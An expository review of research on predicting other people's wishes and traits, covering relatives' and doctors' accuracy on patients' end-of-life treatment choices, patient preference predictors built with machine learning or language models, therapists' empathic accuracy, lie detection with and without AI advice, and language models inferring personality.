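Seeing the pictures helped because people could use their own reactions as a guide. This projection worked because most people react similarly to the same picture. It would work less well for someone with unusual tastes, or for a question on which people are sharply divided.

*The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021) reports three experiments, by researchers at Tilburg University, on whether people ask others for their views when they can. In the first, people predicted how happy someone would be with various divisions of money, and could ask that person questions in a chat window next to the task. Only 12 of 46 asked, and their predictions were no better than those of the people who didn't.

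This is weak evidence against asking, because the person in the chat was working for the researchers and answering from a script, and the correct answers were averages from 26 other people. Most people also know how it feels to get less money than someone else, so they may have had little to learn by asking. In the other two experiments, on product prices and on attitudes about many topics, people who asked did make better predictions, but only 23% asked thoroughly in one and 12.5% in the other.

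The researchers found that confident people were less likely to ask. They also cite research in which gift givers wrongly believed that a recipient would appreciate a present less if it came from the recipient's wish list. In the last experiment, telling some participants that asking was the best strategy didn't lead them to ask more.

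## Relatives predicting patients' treatment choices

When a patient is in a coma, his relatives cannot ask him what he wants, so they have to make a substituted judgment from what they already know about him. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into the factual question of what the patient would choose in this situation if he still could, and the moral claim that the right treatment is the one he would have chosen. Medical researchers have tested how well relatives answer the factual question. Ethicists disagree about the moral claim, and their disagreement has become more pressing because a crude statistical rule can predict patients' choices about as well as their families do.

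### How often relatives are right

Researchers usually ask a patient what he would want in hypothetical illnesses, such as whether he would want resuscitation if his heart stopped, and separately ask a relative to predict his answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, pooled 16 such studies, in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates considered 151 scenarios. The surrogates were right in 68% of 19,526 predictions. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and talking about treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

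Spalding (2021), in *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making*, reviewed 25 studies and also concluded that agreement was poor, but warned that the studies varied in quality and that their results might not apply widely.

The 68% is an average over easy and hard questions. Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, recruited 64 Swiss families and picked one member of each at random to play the patient. That person imagined eight states of health, such as a coma or kidney failure, and said whether they would want treatment for three life-threatening complications in each. The other family members predicted the answers, first alone and then together. Their accuracy depended heavily on how much the patients agreed with each other:

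| How patients answered | Average accuracy of families |
|---|---|
| More than 66% wanted treatment | 85% |
| Patients were divided | 60% |
| More than 66% refused treatment | 70% |

A stranger who knew only the majority's answer would also have scored above 66% on the questions in the top and bottom rows. The divided questions are a better test of whether relatives know the individual. Frey and colleagues separated relatives' ability to tell who wanted treatment on these questions from a habit of predicting "yes". Only families who decided together, by discussion or by vote, were clearly better than chance at telling who wanted treatment. Relatives who decided alone may have had some insight, but not enough for a study of this size to detect.

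Across all 24 questions, accuracy varied little with who decided. The surrogate whom the patient would have chosen was right 68% of the time, and the one whom the law would appoint was right 70% of the time. Families were right 71% of the time after a discussion and 72% by majority vote. The vote did well partly because the researchers counted ties as refusals. Counting them as requests for treatment would have lowered its score to 64%.

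### Why relatives get it wrong

Projection is one source of error. Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in Surrogate Decisions about Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments*, asked surrogates what they would want for themselves and what they thought the patient would want. The surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patients'.

Relatives also lean toward treatment when they are unsure, which helps explain why Frey and colleagues' families predicted more accurately when most patients wanted treatment. Perhaps people are more cautious with someone else's life than with their own. A daughter may find it easier to live with having treated a father who wanted to die than with having let him die when he wanted to live. Projection probably doesn't explain the lean toward treatment, because the patient in each family was chosen at random, so the relatives'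 own wishes should have been about the same as the patients' on average.

### Giving relatives written instructions

An advance directive seems likely to help surrogates predict a patient's choices, since it tells them the patient's wishes. Ditto and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Advance directives as acts of communication* with 401 outpatients aged 65 or older and the surrogates they had chosen, mostly spouses and children. Each surrogate predicted whether the patient would want four life-sustaining treatments in nine illnesses.

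The researchers randomly assigned the pairs to five groups. Surrogates in one group made their predictions without help. In the other four, they first read a directive the patient had filled in, which covered either specific medical scenarios or the patient's values. In two of these four groups, the surrogate and patient also discussed the directive.

None of this significantly improved the surrogates' accuracy for any illness or treatment. With about 80 pairs in each group, the trial could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points, but probably not a large one.

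The result is surprising because people in Eyal and colleagues' last experiment predicted their partners' opinions much better after asking about them. But they had asked about the same statements they were tested on. A directive can't cover every illness, so the surrogate still has to work out what it implies for the ones it leaves out. The father may have written that he never wants to be "a burden", for instance, without saying whether three weeks on a ventilator would make him one.

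When the patient had not completed a directive before the study, discussing one made the patient and surrogate more comfortable and more confident that the surrogate understood the patient's wishes. This matters to a relative who will have to live with the decision, but it doesn't make the relative's predictions more accurate.

### Patients who change their minds

Relatives can also be marked wrong because patients don't always give the same answer when asked again. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies with usable figures. In 17 of them, more than 70% of patients' preferences stayed the same over time. They didn't calculate an overall average because the definition of stability and the time before patients were asked again varied between studies.

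If patients repeat 70% of their answers to questions with two options, the highest possible score for a judge is between 70% and 82%, by the method used earlier. If they repeat 90%, the limit is between 90% and 95%. The relatives' 68% is therefore close to the limit for inconsistent patients, but far below it for consistent ones.

Auriemma and colleagues found that treatment preferences were generally more stable among seriously ill patients than among older people without serious illnesses. They were also more stable among people who had more education or had already planned their care. Preferences to refuse treatment were more stable than preferences to receive it. A daughter would therefore have less excuse for guessing wrong if her father had been ill for years and had repeatedly refused treatment than if he were healthy and had once said he would like to try everything.

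Murali and colleagues' 2025 review found much more instability than earlier reviews, which they argue relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart. In the better studies they reviewed, each additional round of questions raised the share of patients who changed their answers at least once by about 7 percentage points, close to what the earlier calculation would predict from slips alone. But they also cite a study that asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and mood.

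Real changes of mind make the bedside harder than the test. Suppose the daughter has a 68% chance of correctly predicting what her father would say today, and there is a 20% chance that he will feel the opposite way when he falls ill. If her mistakes are unrelated to his changes of mind, her prediction will match his later wish with probability

0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.61.

The second term covers cases in which she is wrong today but he later comes around to the answer she gave.

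### Predicting choices from other patients

Doctors could instead use other people's preferences to predict what the father wants. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea in 2007. They used polls of Americans to derive a rule that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it.

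The researchers applied the rule to the scenarios from the earlier studies that contained enough information. It matched the patients' choices 78.5% of the time, and surrogates matched them 78.4% of the time. Both scores were well above 68% because these scenarios were easier than most. Many of the descriptions gave no exact odds, so the researchers had to decide how to apply the rule to words like "unlikely". But an earlier study that Frey and colleagues cite had a similar result, with surrogates scoring 74% and a statistical rule scoring 75%.

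The rule uses only the father's medical condition, so relatives' knowledge of him seems to add little to their average score. That knowledge may still help, but other mistakes, such as overestimating how much he would want treatment, may offset the benefit.

Two methods with equal scores can also make different mistakes, as in the earlier example of 100 patients. A rule that predicts refusal for everyone in a permanent coma is wrong about everyone who would want to live, whereas relatives with the same score would probably identify some of those people. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that models trained on the general population may misrepresent minorities in this way. For example, Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation. This partly reflects historical mistrust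 of medicine, so a model trained on past orders might predict that patients want to be resuscitated when they actually distrust the hospital.

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes, they wanted to survey many people about their backgrounds, values, experiences and treatment preferences, then use the answers to predict what a similar patient would want.

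Starke and colleagues built the first such predictor with machine learning, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). Their best accuracy was 70.6%, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and aging. They compared this favorably with typical estimates for human surrogates, but those surrogates had answered different questions about different people. The score is hard to interpret without a population baseline for the same participants.

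### Predictors trained on one person

Many ethicists objected that a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on what people of the same age or religion want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), by the bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues, proposed to address this with a digital twin, a language model further trained on the patient's own emails, medical records, earlier treatment decisions and other writing. Doctors could then ask it what the patient would want.

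The proposal begins with a case in which such a tool might help. A 26-year-old woman suffers severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue tube feeding. A rule based on other women her age would leave out everything her husband and parents know about her.

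By April 2026, Earp's team had not yet finished a prototype. As evidence that one could work, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a study in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that used two-hour interviews to build simulations of about a thousand people. The simulations matched those people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues write that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most human surrogates. But the study's 85% is relative to people's own consistency. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations' accuracy would be 68%, the same as the average for surrogates, though on different questions.

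In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people tried something closer to a personal predictor by training an AI agent to make care decisions for them. In each of five scenarios, they told the agent whether they agreed with its recommendation and how it could improve. Their lifestyle preferences stayed the same from round to round, but their goals for care and their views on pain and cost varied more. Two participants revised their preferences after disagreeing with the agent. They may have been correcting its mistakes about them, or the exercise may have changed what they wanted.

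### Whether accuracy is the right aim

A more accurate predictor would be an improvement only if patients want their treatment to match their predicted choice. Frey and colleagues asked 618 people online and 50 people in retirement homes how they would want others to decide for them, or how they would want to decide for a relative. Both groups ranked a surrogate chosen by the patient first, then a family discussion, then a family vote, and a statistical rule last. But the researchers didn't ask them to choose between a relative who is right 68% of the time and a rule that is right 80%, and some might have preferred the rule.

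Some patients care more about who makes the decision than about what it is. A father might want his daughter to choose, even if she chooses differently than he would have, because he trusts her or wants to spare her from guilt. A score based on his treatment preferences would then count her choice as a mistake, even though he wanted her to decide.

Defenders of predictors can reasonably reply that how patients want the decision made is one more preference to take into account. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that people could use their advance directives to say whether they would rather rely on a surrogate or a statistical prediction. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) suggest that a personalized predictor could also estimate how much weight the patient would give to the views of family and doctors. For the father, it might predict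 that he would refuse the ventilator but want his daughter to have the final say.

This doesn't help if the father had no settled preference. A predictor might still report a 60% chance that he would refuse the ventilator, but that could mean either that he probably had a firm objection or that he had never thought about it. In the second case, neither the predictor nor his daughter has a preference to discover. Some ethicists would therefore stop asking surrogates for predictions. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes an alternative in which the surrogate tells the doctors about the patient's values and interests, and the doctors recommend a treatment. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose using AI predictions to help decide what is in a patient's best interests.

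There is also disagreement about which preference to predict. Suppose a man always refused injections because he was terrified of needles. The accurate prediction is that he would refuse a drip that could save his life. The ethicist Schwan argues that a predictor should instead identify the treatment that best fits a patient's values and commitments, and Earp and colleagues agree.

That seems right for the man who fears needles, but it makes predictors much harder to test. If the model predicts that the father would accept a ventilator and he says he would refuse, the model may be wrong, or he may be speaking out of fear. Someone has to decide which of his choices count as errors, and they can't do that from his behavior alone, as in the example of the woman and the cake.

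The philosopher Annoni objects that even a perfect prediction would not respect the patient's autonomy, because autonomy requires people to take part in decisions about themselves. Earp and colleagues reply that a personalized predictor draws on the patient's own recorded words and behavior. Annoni answers that a remark in an email is not a decision about treatment. His argument applies equally to a relative's accurate guess, unless the patient chose that relative to make the decision.

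*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a patient preference predictor, but surrogates wanted to control how it was used. Some interviewees worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care. The other five said they would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests rather than by substituted judgment, so a better prediction would not have changed their decisions.

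In Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that relatives and doctors might feel obliged to follow an accurate predictor, even when they believed another choice was better for the patient. Earp and colleagues say that families should be able to decline the predictor unless the patient is known to have wanted it, and that people should remain responsible for the decision. They also think a prediction that conflicts with a relative's judgment could be useful, because it might lead a daughter to notice that she was protecting herself from grief rather than following her father's wishes.

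### Predict the patient's answer, or find what the patient said?

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that personalized predictors are unnecessary when a patient's records contain evidence of what she wanted, because people can read that evidence directly. Without such evidence, the paper argues, a predictor will fall back on patterns from the general population, but its answer may sound as if it came from her.

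Marchegiani's example is Alice, who has severe brain damage after a car crash and would be completely paralyzed if she survived. A month earlier, in a long conversation with a close friend, she had written that she couldn't think of anything worse than being paralyzed, brain-damaged and "hooked to a machine". A trained model might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but its prediction wouldn't show when she said this, to whom, or how seriously.

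In a harder version of the case, the evidence about Alice's views conflicts. For most of her life she belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralyzed people, and she often repeated this view. Recently she had begun to doubt it, but she told only one friend and let her family think she still held the view. Marchegiani thinks the model would probably reproduce the older view because it appears more often in her writing.

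Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find relevant statements in the patient's records and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. Relatives and doctors would interpret them. Marchegiani concedes that this would expose more private information about the patient and the people the patient wrote to than a prediction would.

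Earp and colleagues had answered some similar objections a month earlier. They argue that how much a model relies on general patterns depends on how its developers train it, so only experiments can show whether this is a serious problem. They also say that a model could give a reason for its prediction, such as an email in which the patient described a friend's father after a stroke, and relatives could judge whether the reason was good. But a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its prediction, or cite an email that doesn't exist. The relatives would need to see the email itself, which Marchegiani's tool would show them.

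Marchegiani is right that a personal tone can make a guess look like evidence, but the dilemma overlooks that evidence about people is often suggestive without being decisive. The father may never have mentioned ventilators, but he may have refused a walking stick, hated being driven anywhere and left the hospital early after two operations. Together, these facts make it more likely that he would refuse a ventilator, though they don't settle the question. Marchegiani would count an inference from such habits as a population-level correlation, since it relies on knowing how people who live like this tend to feel about ventilators. The father's daughter would have to reason in much the same way.

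The search tool also depends on relatives to interpret what it finds. In the trial by Ditto and colleagues, surrogates who read what patients had written about their wishes predicted the patients' choices no more accurately than surrogates who hadn't. Old messages might work better, because they could show what the patient felt on a particular occasion, but nobody has shown that they do.

Earp and colleagues defend predictors mainly by comparing them with current practice. A predictor no better than the average surrogate would still help patients who have no relatives who can speak for them. Critics say hospitals should focus on advance directives instead, but campaigns to promote them have had limited success for decades. Frey and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 16,678 deceased Americans had left a living will. Earp and colleagues suggest that a predictor could draft a directive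 for a healthy person to correct and approve. This avoids several of the objections, because the person can reject wrong guesses and decides what the final document says.

No test can show directly which tool is best for patients who have already lost the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues propose comparing predictors and relatives on hypothetical questions and, where possible, studying people whose preferences were recorded shortly before they lost capacity. To test Marchegiani's alternative in the same way, researchers could give some relatives a model's prediction and others the patient's own messages, then compare both groups' answers with those of patients who can still speak for themselves.

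## Whether professionals judge people better

Practice might be expected to make professionals better judges of people than a relative or a stranger. The doctor who asks the daughter what her father would want has probably treated many patients in his condition. Therapists regularly listen for what clients feel, and detectives for signs that a suspect is lying.

But practice improves judgment only under certain conditions. The people being judged have to show signs that reliably accompany what the judge is trying to infer, and the judge has to learn quickly and often whether those inferences were right. A weather forecaster who predicts rain has pressure charts to work from and knows the answer the next day. People who judge others for a living often lack good signs, good feedback or both.

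### Therapists

A therapist has plenty of evidence, because clients talk at length about what troubles them, but the feedback on the therapist's guesses is worse. If the therapist suggests that a client is angry with her mother, the client may agree out of politeness, or deny it because she hasn't admitted it to herself. Often the therapist doesn't share the guess and never finds out whether it was right.

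Hassenstab (2007) compared 19 therapists with 19 similar people in other lines of work. The therapists were no better at inferring people's feelings from their faces, but they were better at making inferences from language. Their work may have developed this skill, or people who are good with language may be more likely to become therapists.

Following the same people through their training helps separate these explanations. In *Trainee psychotherapists' emotion recognition accuracy during 1.5 years of psychotherapy education*, Döllinger, Letellier and colleagues (2023) tested students in Stockholm before and after they treated their first patients under supervision. The trainees started out moderately better than other undergraduates at recognizing emotions that actors expressed with their faces, bodies and voices. A year and a half later, only the other undergraduates had improved. More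 than half of the 154 participants dropped out, so the comparison is weak, but it gives no sign that the training helped. The trainees had often discussed their patients' emotions, but the program included no standardized practice in recognizing them.

Targeted practice improves emotion recognition, at least for a while. In *Trainee psychotherapists' emotion recognition accuracy improves after training*, Döllinger, Högman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 68 trainees to different computer exercises, done once a week for three weeks. Those who practiced with faces, movement and voices improved more than the others on a similar test a week later. After a year, they still had an advantage on clips with only sound or only pictures, but not on clips with both. They never gained an advantage on a separate test about patients in medical settings.

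These tests use a fixed list of emotions. Marangoni and colleagues (1995) instead used Ickes's empathic accuracy test, with films of simulated therapy sessions. Judges became more accurate as they saw more of a client, and they improved faster if they learned what the client had reported, according to the summary in *Increasing Empathic Accuracy Through Practice and Feedback in a Clinical Interviewing Course* (Barone, Hutchings and colleagues, 2005).

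Barone and colleagues then tried feedback in a real course for first-year clinical psychology students. In two classes, students guessed what a classmate playing a client was thinking and feeling, and the classmate told them the answer. Three other classes did ordinary role-play. At the beginning and end of the semester, 54 students guessed the thoughts and feelings of a real client in a film, earning up to 2 points per guess. For feelings, average scores rose from 0.93 to 1.24 in the classes with feedback and from 0.88 to 1.01 in the others. Both increases were partly due to the second film being easier. For thoughts, scores stayed at about 0.4 in both groups.

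Feelings may be easier to learn to infer because there are fewer of them. A student who often hears that clients were anxious or frustrated learns which feelings are common in therapy, and can use that knowledge with the next client. Thoughts are too varied for this to work. The students' scores at the start of the semester also hardly predicted their scores at the end, so the test may not have measured a stable skill. But Marangoni and colleagues found that people who read one client well tended to read other clients well.

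*Therapists' Empathic Accuracy Toward Their Clients' Emotions* (Atzil-Slonim, Bar-Kalifa and colleagues, 2019) compared how 62 therapists rated the emotions of 93 clients after each therapy session with how the clients rated their own. The therapists tracked changes in their clients' emotions accurately, but they overestimated negative emotions and underestimated positive ones. Their own feelings also influenced their judgments, much as relatives' wishes influence their predictions. When therapists misjudged a client's positive emotions, the client tended to report more symptoms at the next session.

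### Doctors

Doctors who predict what an unconscious patient would want get no feedback, because the patient can't tell them. They could learn by asking patients who are still able to answer, but they seldom do. In *Substituted judgment* (1991), Seckler, Meier and colleagues asked chronically ill elderly patients whether they would want resuscitation, both in their current health and if they developed dementia. Only 7% had ever discussed this with their doctor, yet 90% expected their doctor to represent their wishes accurately.

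The doctors and close relatives in the study predicted the patients' answers correctly between 59% and 88% of the time, depending on the scenario and who was predicting. But kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance given by the earlier formula, was never above 0.3. A doctor who knows only how many patients want treatment would have a kappa of 0.

Druley, Ditto and colleagues (1993), in *Physicians' Predictions of Elderly Outpatients' Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatment*, found even less insight into individuals. Seventeen doctors at a family practice in Ohio predicted the wishes of 57 patients aged 65 or over, whom they had known for about two and a half years on average. The last column is calculated from the patients' answers:

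| Situation and treatment | Doctors' predictions correct | Score for always predicting refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Coma, resuscitation | 72% | 79% |
| Coma, artificial feeding | 61% | 74% |
| Severe dementia, resuscitation | 75% | 82% |
| Severe dementia, artificial feeding | 61% | 74% |

The doctors knew that most patients would refuse, and predicted roughly the right number of refusals, but they couldn't tell which patients would accept. Their predictions matched the patients' choices no better than chance in any of the four cases. They would have been right more often if they had predicted refusal for everyone.

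This study also gave the doctors feedback they normally lack. After making each prediction, the doctor interviewed the patient and heard the real answer. Doctors correctly predicted an average of 45% of the answers for their first interview and 80% for their third, but the later average includes fewer doctors because some interviewed only one patient.

The doctors may have improved this quickly simply by learning that most patients don't want treatment in such extreme conditions, as Druley and colleagues acknowledge. Doctors who had interviewed more patients were more likely to predict that the next one would refuse artificial feeding, and always predicting refusal would have scored 77% overall. Knowing what most patients want can still help a doctor who has to decide about a stranger.

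Ordinary experience didn't have the same effect. Doctors who had known a patient longer were no more accurate, and the residents, who were still in training, did better than the faculty (71% versus 61%). Only four faculty members took part, so that difference may not mean much.

Relatives seem to predict patients' treatment wishes better than doctors do. In *Accuracy of primary care and hospital-based physicians' predictions of elderly outpatients' treatment* (Coppola et al., 2001), relatives were more accurate than the patients' own doctors and than emergency and intensive care doctors who had never met the patients. The hospital doctors were the least accurate when they had no information about the patient's wishes. A directive describing what the patient wanted in specific illnesses improved their predictions for some scenarios. It didn't help the patients' own doctors, just as directives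 didn't help relatives in the trial by Ditto and colleagues. Written instructions may be most useful to someone who knows nothing else about the patient, which is often the position of the doctor in charge in an emergency.

Doctors may also misjudge how much patients care about things other than survival. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which most seriously ill patients considered incontinence, depending on a breathing tube or needing care from others to be as bad as death or worse, and a trial in which clinicians' beliefs about patients' treatment preferences often differed from what the patients said. In another study it cites, the care orders in patients' records matched their stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. Not all of those mismatches are errors of judgment, since a doctor may know what a patient wants and fail to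 write it down.

### Police and other lie catchers

Detecting a lie means inferring that the speaker intends to make someone believe something false. Lie detection is the best-studied professional judgment of this kind, partly because researchers tell people whether to lie, and so know who is lying without relying on self-report.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people, who tried to tell strangers' lies from truths without special training or equipment. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In 20 comparisons, professionals such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors judged the same statements as other people. The two groups were about equally accurate, with the nonprofessionals ahead by 0.025 standard deviations. Across the wider set of studies, professionals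 were more suspicious but not clearly more accurate.

In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) give two possible explanations. Judges may look for the wrong signs, or there may be few good signs to find. Bond and DePaulo's results offer some support for both. People around the world believe that liars fidget and avoid eye contact, but speakers who badly want to be believed look dishonest whether or not they are lying. Judges who saw a silent video were right 50.5% of the time, close to chance, while those who could hear the speaker were right 53% to 54% of the time. People judging thoughts and feelings also learn more from what someone says than from how they look.

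If there are few good signs of lying, teaching police to watch more closely won't help much, but changing the interview might. An investigator can hold back evidence until the suspect has committed to a story, or make the conversation mentally harder for someone who is inventing one. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges who use such techniques, or structured ways of analyzing a statement, can reach about 70% accuracy. Bond and DePaulo had dismissed occasional scores of 70% in single experiments as luck, but some of the newer evidence comes from reviews of many studies.

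Police also get poor feedback. Bond and DePaulo note that when people describe how they discovered a lie, they rarely mention the liar's behavior at the time. They usually mention physical evidence or information from a third party, which emerged days, weeks or even months later. By then, a detective may not remember how the suspect sounded. A detective who wrongly disbelieves an honest witness may never learn of the mistake, because the witness's protests sound much like a liar's.

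### Why truths are easier to spot than lies

The judges in Bond and DePaulo's review correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. This gap comes mostly from truth bias, the tendency to believe what one is told, rather than from any special skill at recognizing honesty. Someone who believed everything would identify all the truths and none of the lies, and would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of each without being able to tell them apart. The judges believed 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies, and only this 8-point difference reflects an ability to tell them apart.

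The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains the bias with truth-default theory, which holds that people assume honesty because lying is rare, and become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an inconsistency or a warning from someone else. Bond and DePaulo add that people are reluctant to call someone a liar, especially someone they are talking to. Judges classified 65% of statements as true when they talked with the speaker, and about 55% when they watched someone else do so.

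Believing people is a sensible policy when most of them are honest. If one statement in ten is a lie, the average judge, who correctly identifies 61% of truths and 47% of lies, would be right about 60% of the time (0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47%), but someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. Laboratory tests understate how well trust works because half the statements in them are usually lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind.

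A detective may face more liars than most people do, and missing one can have serious consequences. A detective who becomes more suspicious without getting better at telling lies from truths will catch more liars but also accuse more honest people.

### Lie detection with advice from a machine

Software might find signs of lying that people miss. Loconte and colleagues cite a study of interview transcripts in which non-experts were right 54.7% of the time, experts 59.4% and a machine-learning program up to 77.3%. But such programs often do much worse on new kinds of statements, and few people would want a court to rely on one without a human making the final decision.

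Loconte and colleagues therefore tested what people do with a machine's advice. They had 373 people read ten statements each, about events such as surgery, a car accident or a missed deadline. Each statement came with a prediction that the researchers had made up but presented as the output of an AI lie detector, shown on a slider from "very confident it's a lie" to "very confident it's true". Participants then gave their own rating on the same kind of slider. The researchers set the predictions to be right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other, and told each group how accurate its supposed detector was.

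They scored the ratings by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen truth gets a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen lie, where 0.5 is guessing. The good model's predictions had an AUC of 0.90, but the people it advised reached only 0.76. With the poor model, the figures were 0.54 for the model and 0.57 for the people, a difference that could be due to chance. No group judged the statements without advice, so we can't tell exactly how much the good model helped, but the people it advised would have done much better by copying its predictions.

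People departed furthest from the model's predictions when it was most confident that someone was lying. When it predicted that a statement was true, the gap didn't grow significantly with its confidence. Reluctance to give extreme ratings on the slider could explain part of the first result, since it would keep people far from a confident prediction even when they agreed with it, but it should have affected both kinds of prediction equally. Participants seem to have been unwilling to make a strong accusation based on a machine's prediction. Those who thought they were better than the model at spotting lies also departed from it more.

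The same thing can happen with a real program. Loconte and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which an algorithm was right 69% of the time on its own. When people could adjust or overrule its judgments, accuracy fell to chance.

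## Machines compared with human judges of the same people

Besides judging whether people are lying, software can infer their personalities, preferences and values. Researchers have compared its inferences with those of friends, relatives and strangers. The fairest comparison would give a machine and a human the same evidence about the same people, ask both the same question and score both against the same answers. Most studies don't meet this standard, often because nobody asked the humans to predict anything.

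### From Facebook likes to chatbots

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell made the best-known early comparison in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015). Using data from 86,220 Facebook users who had filled in a personality questionnaire, they trained a statistical model to predict each user's scores from the pages that user had "liked". The model's predictions correlated at 0.56 on average with people's own scores, compared with 0.49 for ratings by a Facebook friend. The model needed 10 likes to be more accurate than the average work colleague and about 300 to match a spouse.

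The model had an advantage over the friends because it was trained on thousands of other users' answers, from which it learned how people with certain likes tend to describe themselves. Friends rarely get to check their impressions against a questionnaire.

Language models can judge personality without this kind of practice. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about as accurate as human observers, even though the observers had more information than social media profiles provide. The observers' ratings correlated at 0.30 on average with people's self-reports. For conscientiousness, the models and the observers agreed with each other more than either agreed with the self-reports. Both may have relied on the same misleading signs or noticed something that people don't see in themselves.

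Agreement among judges can also be mistaken for accuracy. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 ranked 20th of 49 annotators who assessed personality from the same statements. The ranking measured how often each annotator agreed with the others, and agreement was low. The model matched the writers' own test scores 55% of the time, which is hard to interpret without a population baseline.

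Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (November 2026) describes another study, in which ten people and six chatbots rated the same self-descriptions, half written by humans and half by language models. Both groups could draw some conclusions about the writers' personalities, but the chatbots rated the human writers' openness and self-esteem higher than the human raters did. People were better at telling whether a human or a machine had written a text (83% correct, compared with 67% for the chatbots).

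### Diaries and streams of thought

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, gave seven language models transcripts of people either saying whatever came into their heads or keeping short daily video diaries. The models predicted how each person would answer personality questions. Averaging the seven models' ratings gave the closest match to people's own answers, at least as close as friends and relatives typically achieve.

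The University of Michigan's press release, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, turned this into a claim that AI can judge people at least as accurately as "those closest to you". But no friends or relatives judged the participants, as the release states further down. The researchers compared the models with results from earlier studies with different participants. The study had just over 160 participants, too few to establish a small difference between models and friends even if friends had taken part.

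A follow-up by the same team shows how much the result can depend on the criterion. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) studied 108 people who had each recorded about 15 diaries totaling roughly 1,800 words. Six language models used the transcripts to rate psychological problems such as negative emotion, withdrawal from others and lack of self-control. Across people, these ratings correlated at 0.42 on average with what the participants reported in daily surveys. Earlier studies had found correlations of 0.43 to 0.45 for ratings by people who know the person.

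When the researchers instead compared the models' ratings with a general questionnaire from the start of the study, the average correlation was only 0.28. Each diary covered the same day as a survey, so a bad day could affect both. Friends usually give a general opinion of someone, so 0.28 may be the fairer figure to compare with their accuracy.

People also seldom volunteered in their diaries that they had been callous or dishonest, though some admitted it when asked in a survey. The models' ratings of antagonism missed some of this behavior, which a sister or a roommate might have seen.

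Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, had less success with 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. None of their three models' ratings correlated above 0.27 with self-reports, and longer excerpts didn't make the models more accurate. The self-reports came from a ten-question form covering five traits, so noise in people's answers probably accounts for some of the difference. The models also tended to give people moderate to high scores, whatever they had said.

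### Choosing between two lives

Judging someone's personality is different from predicting what they would choose. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed people two life stories at a time and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The 28 stories were a few paragraphs each and described someone's work, family, friends, hobbies, income and death. The researchers randomly varied some details, such as whether the person died at 62 or 88.

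The researchers analyzed 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then chose between the same pairs. The human results were still unpublished, so the model couldn't have learned them from its training data.

Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same life 61% of the time (r = 0.22). GPT-5.4 matched people's choices about 66% of the time when it answered immediately (r = 0.33) and about 68% when it reasoned first (r = 0.36). GPT-5.4's percentages come from the earlier formula, (1 + r) / 2. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they repeated their own choice 74% of the time.

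Two people might choose differently because they want different things or because one of them answered carelessly. To separate these explanations, the researchers assumed that people sometimes choose at random and otherwise pick the life they truly prefer, which is equivalent to the earlier model of slips. People's repeated choices had a correlation of 0.49, which implies that they chose at random between the two lives 30% of the time. Half of those random choices would match their preference anyway, so they chose the life they preferred about 85% of the time.

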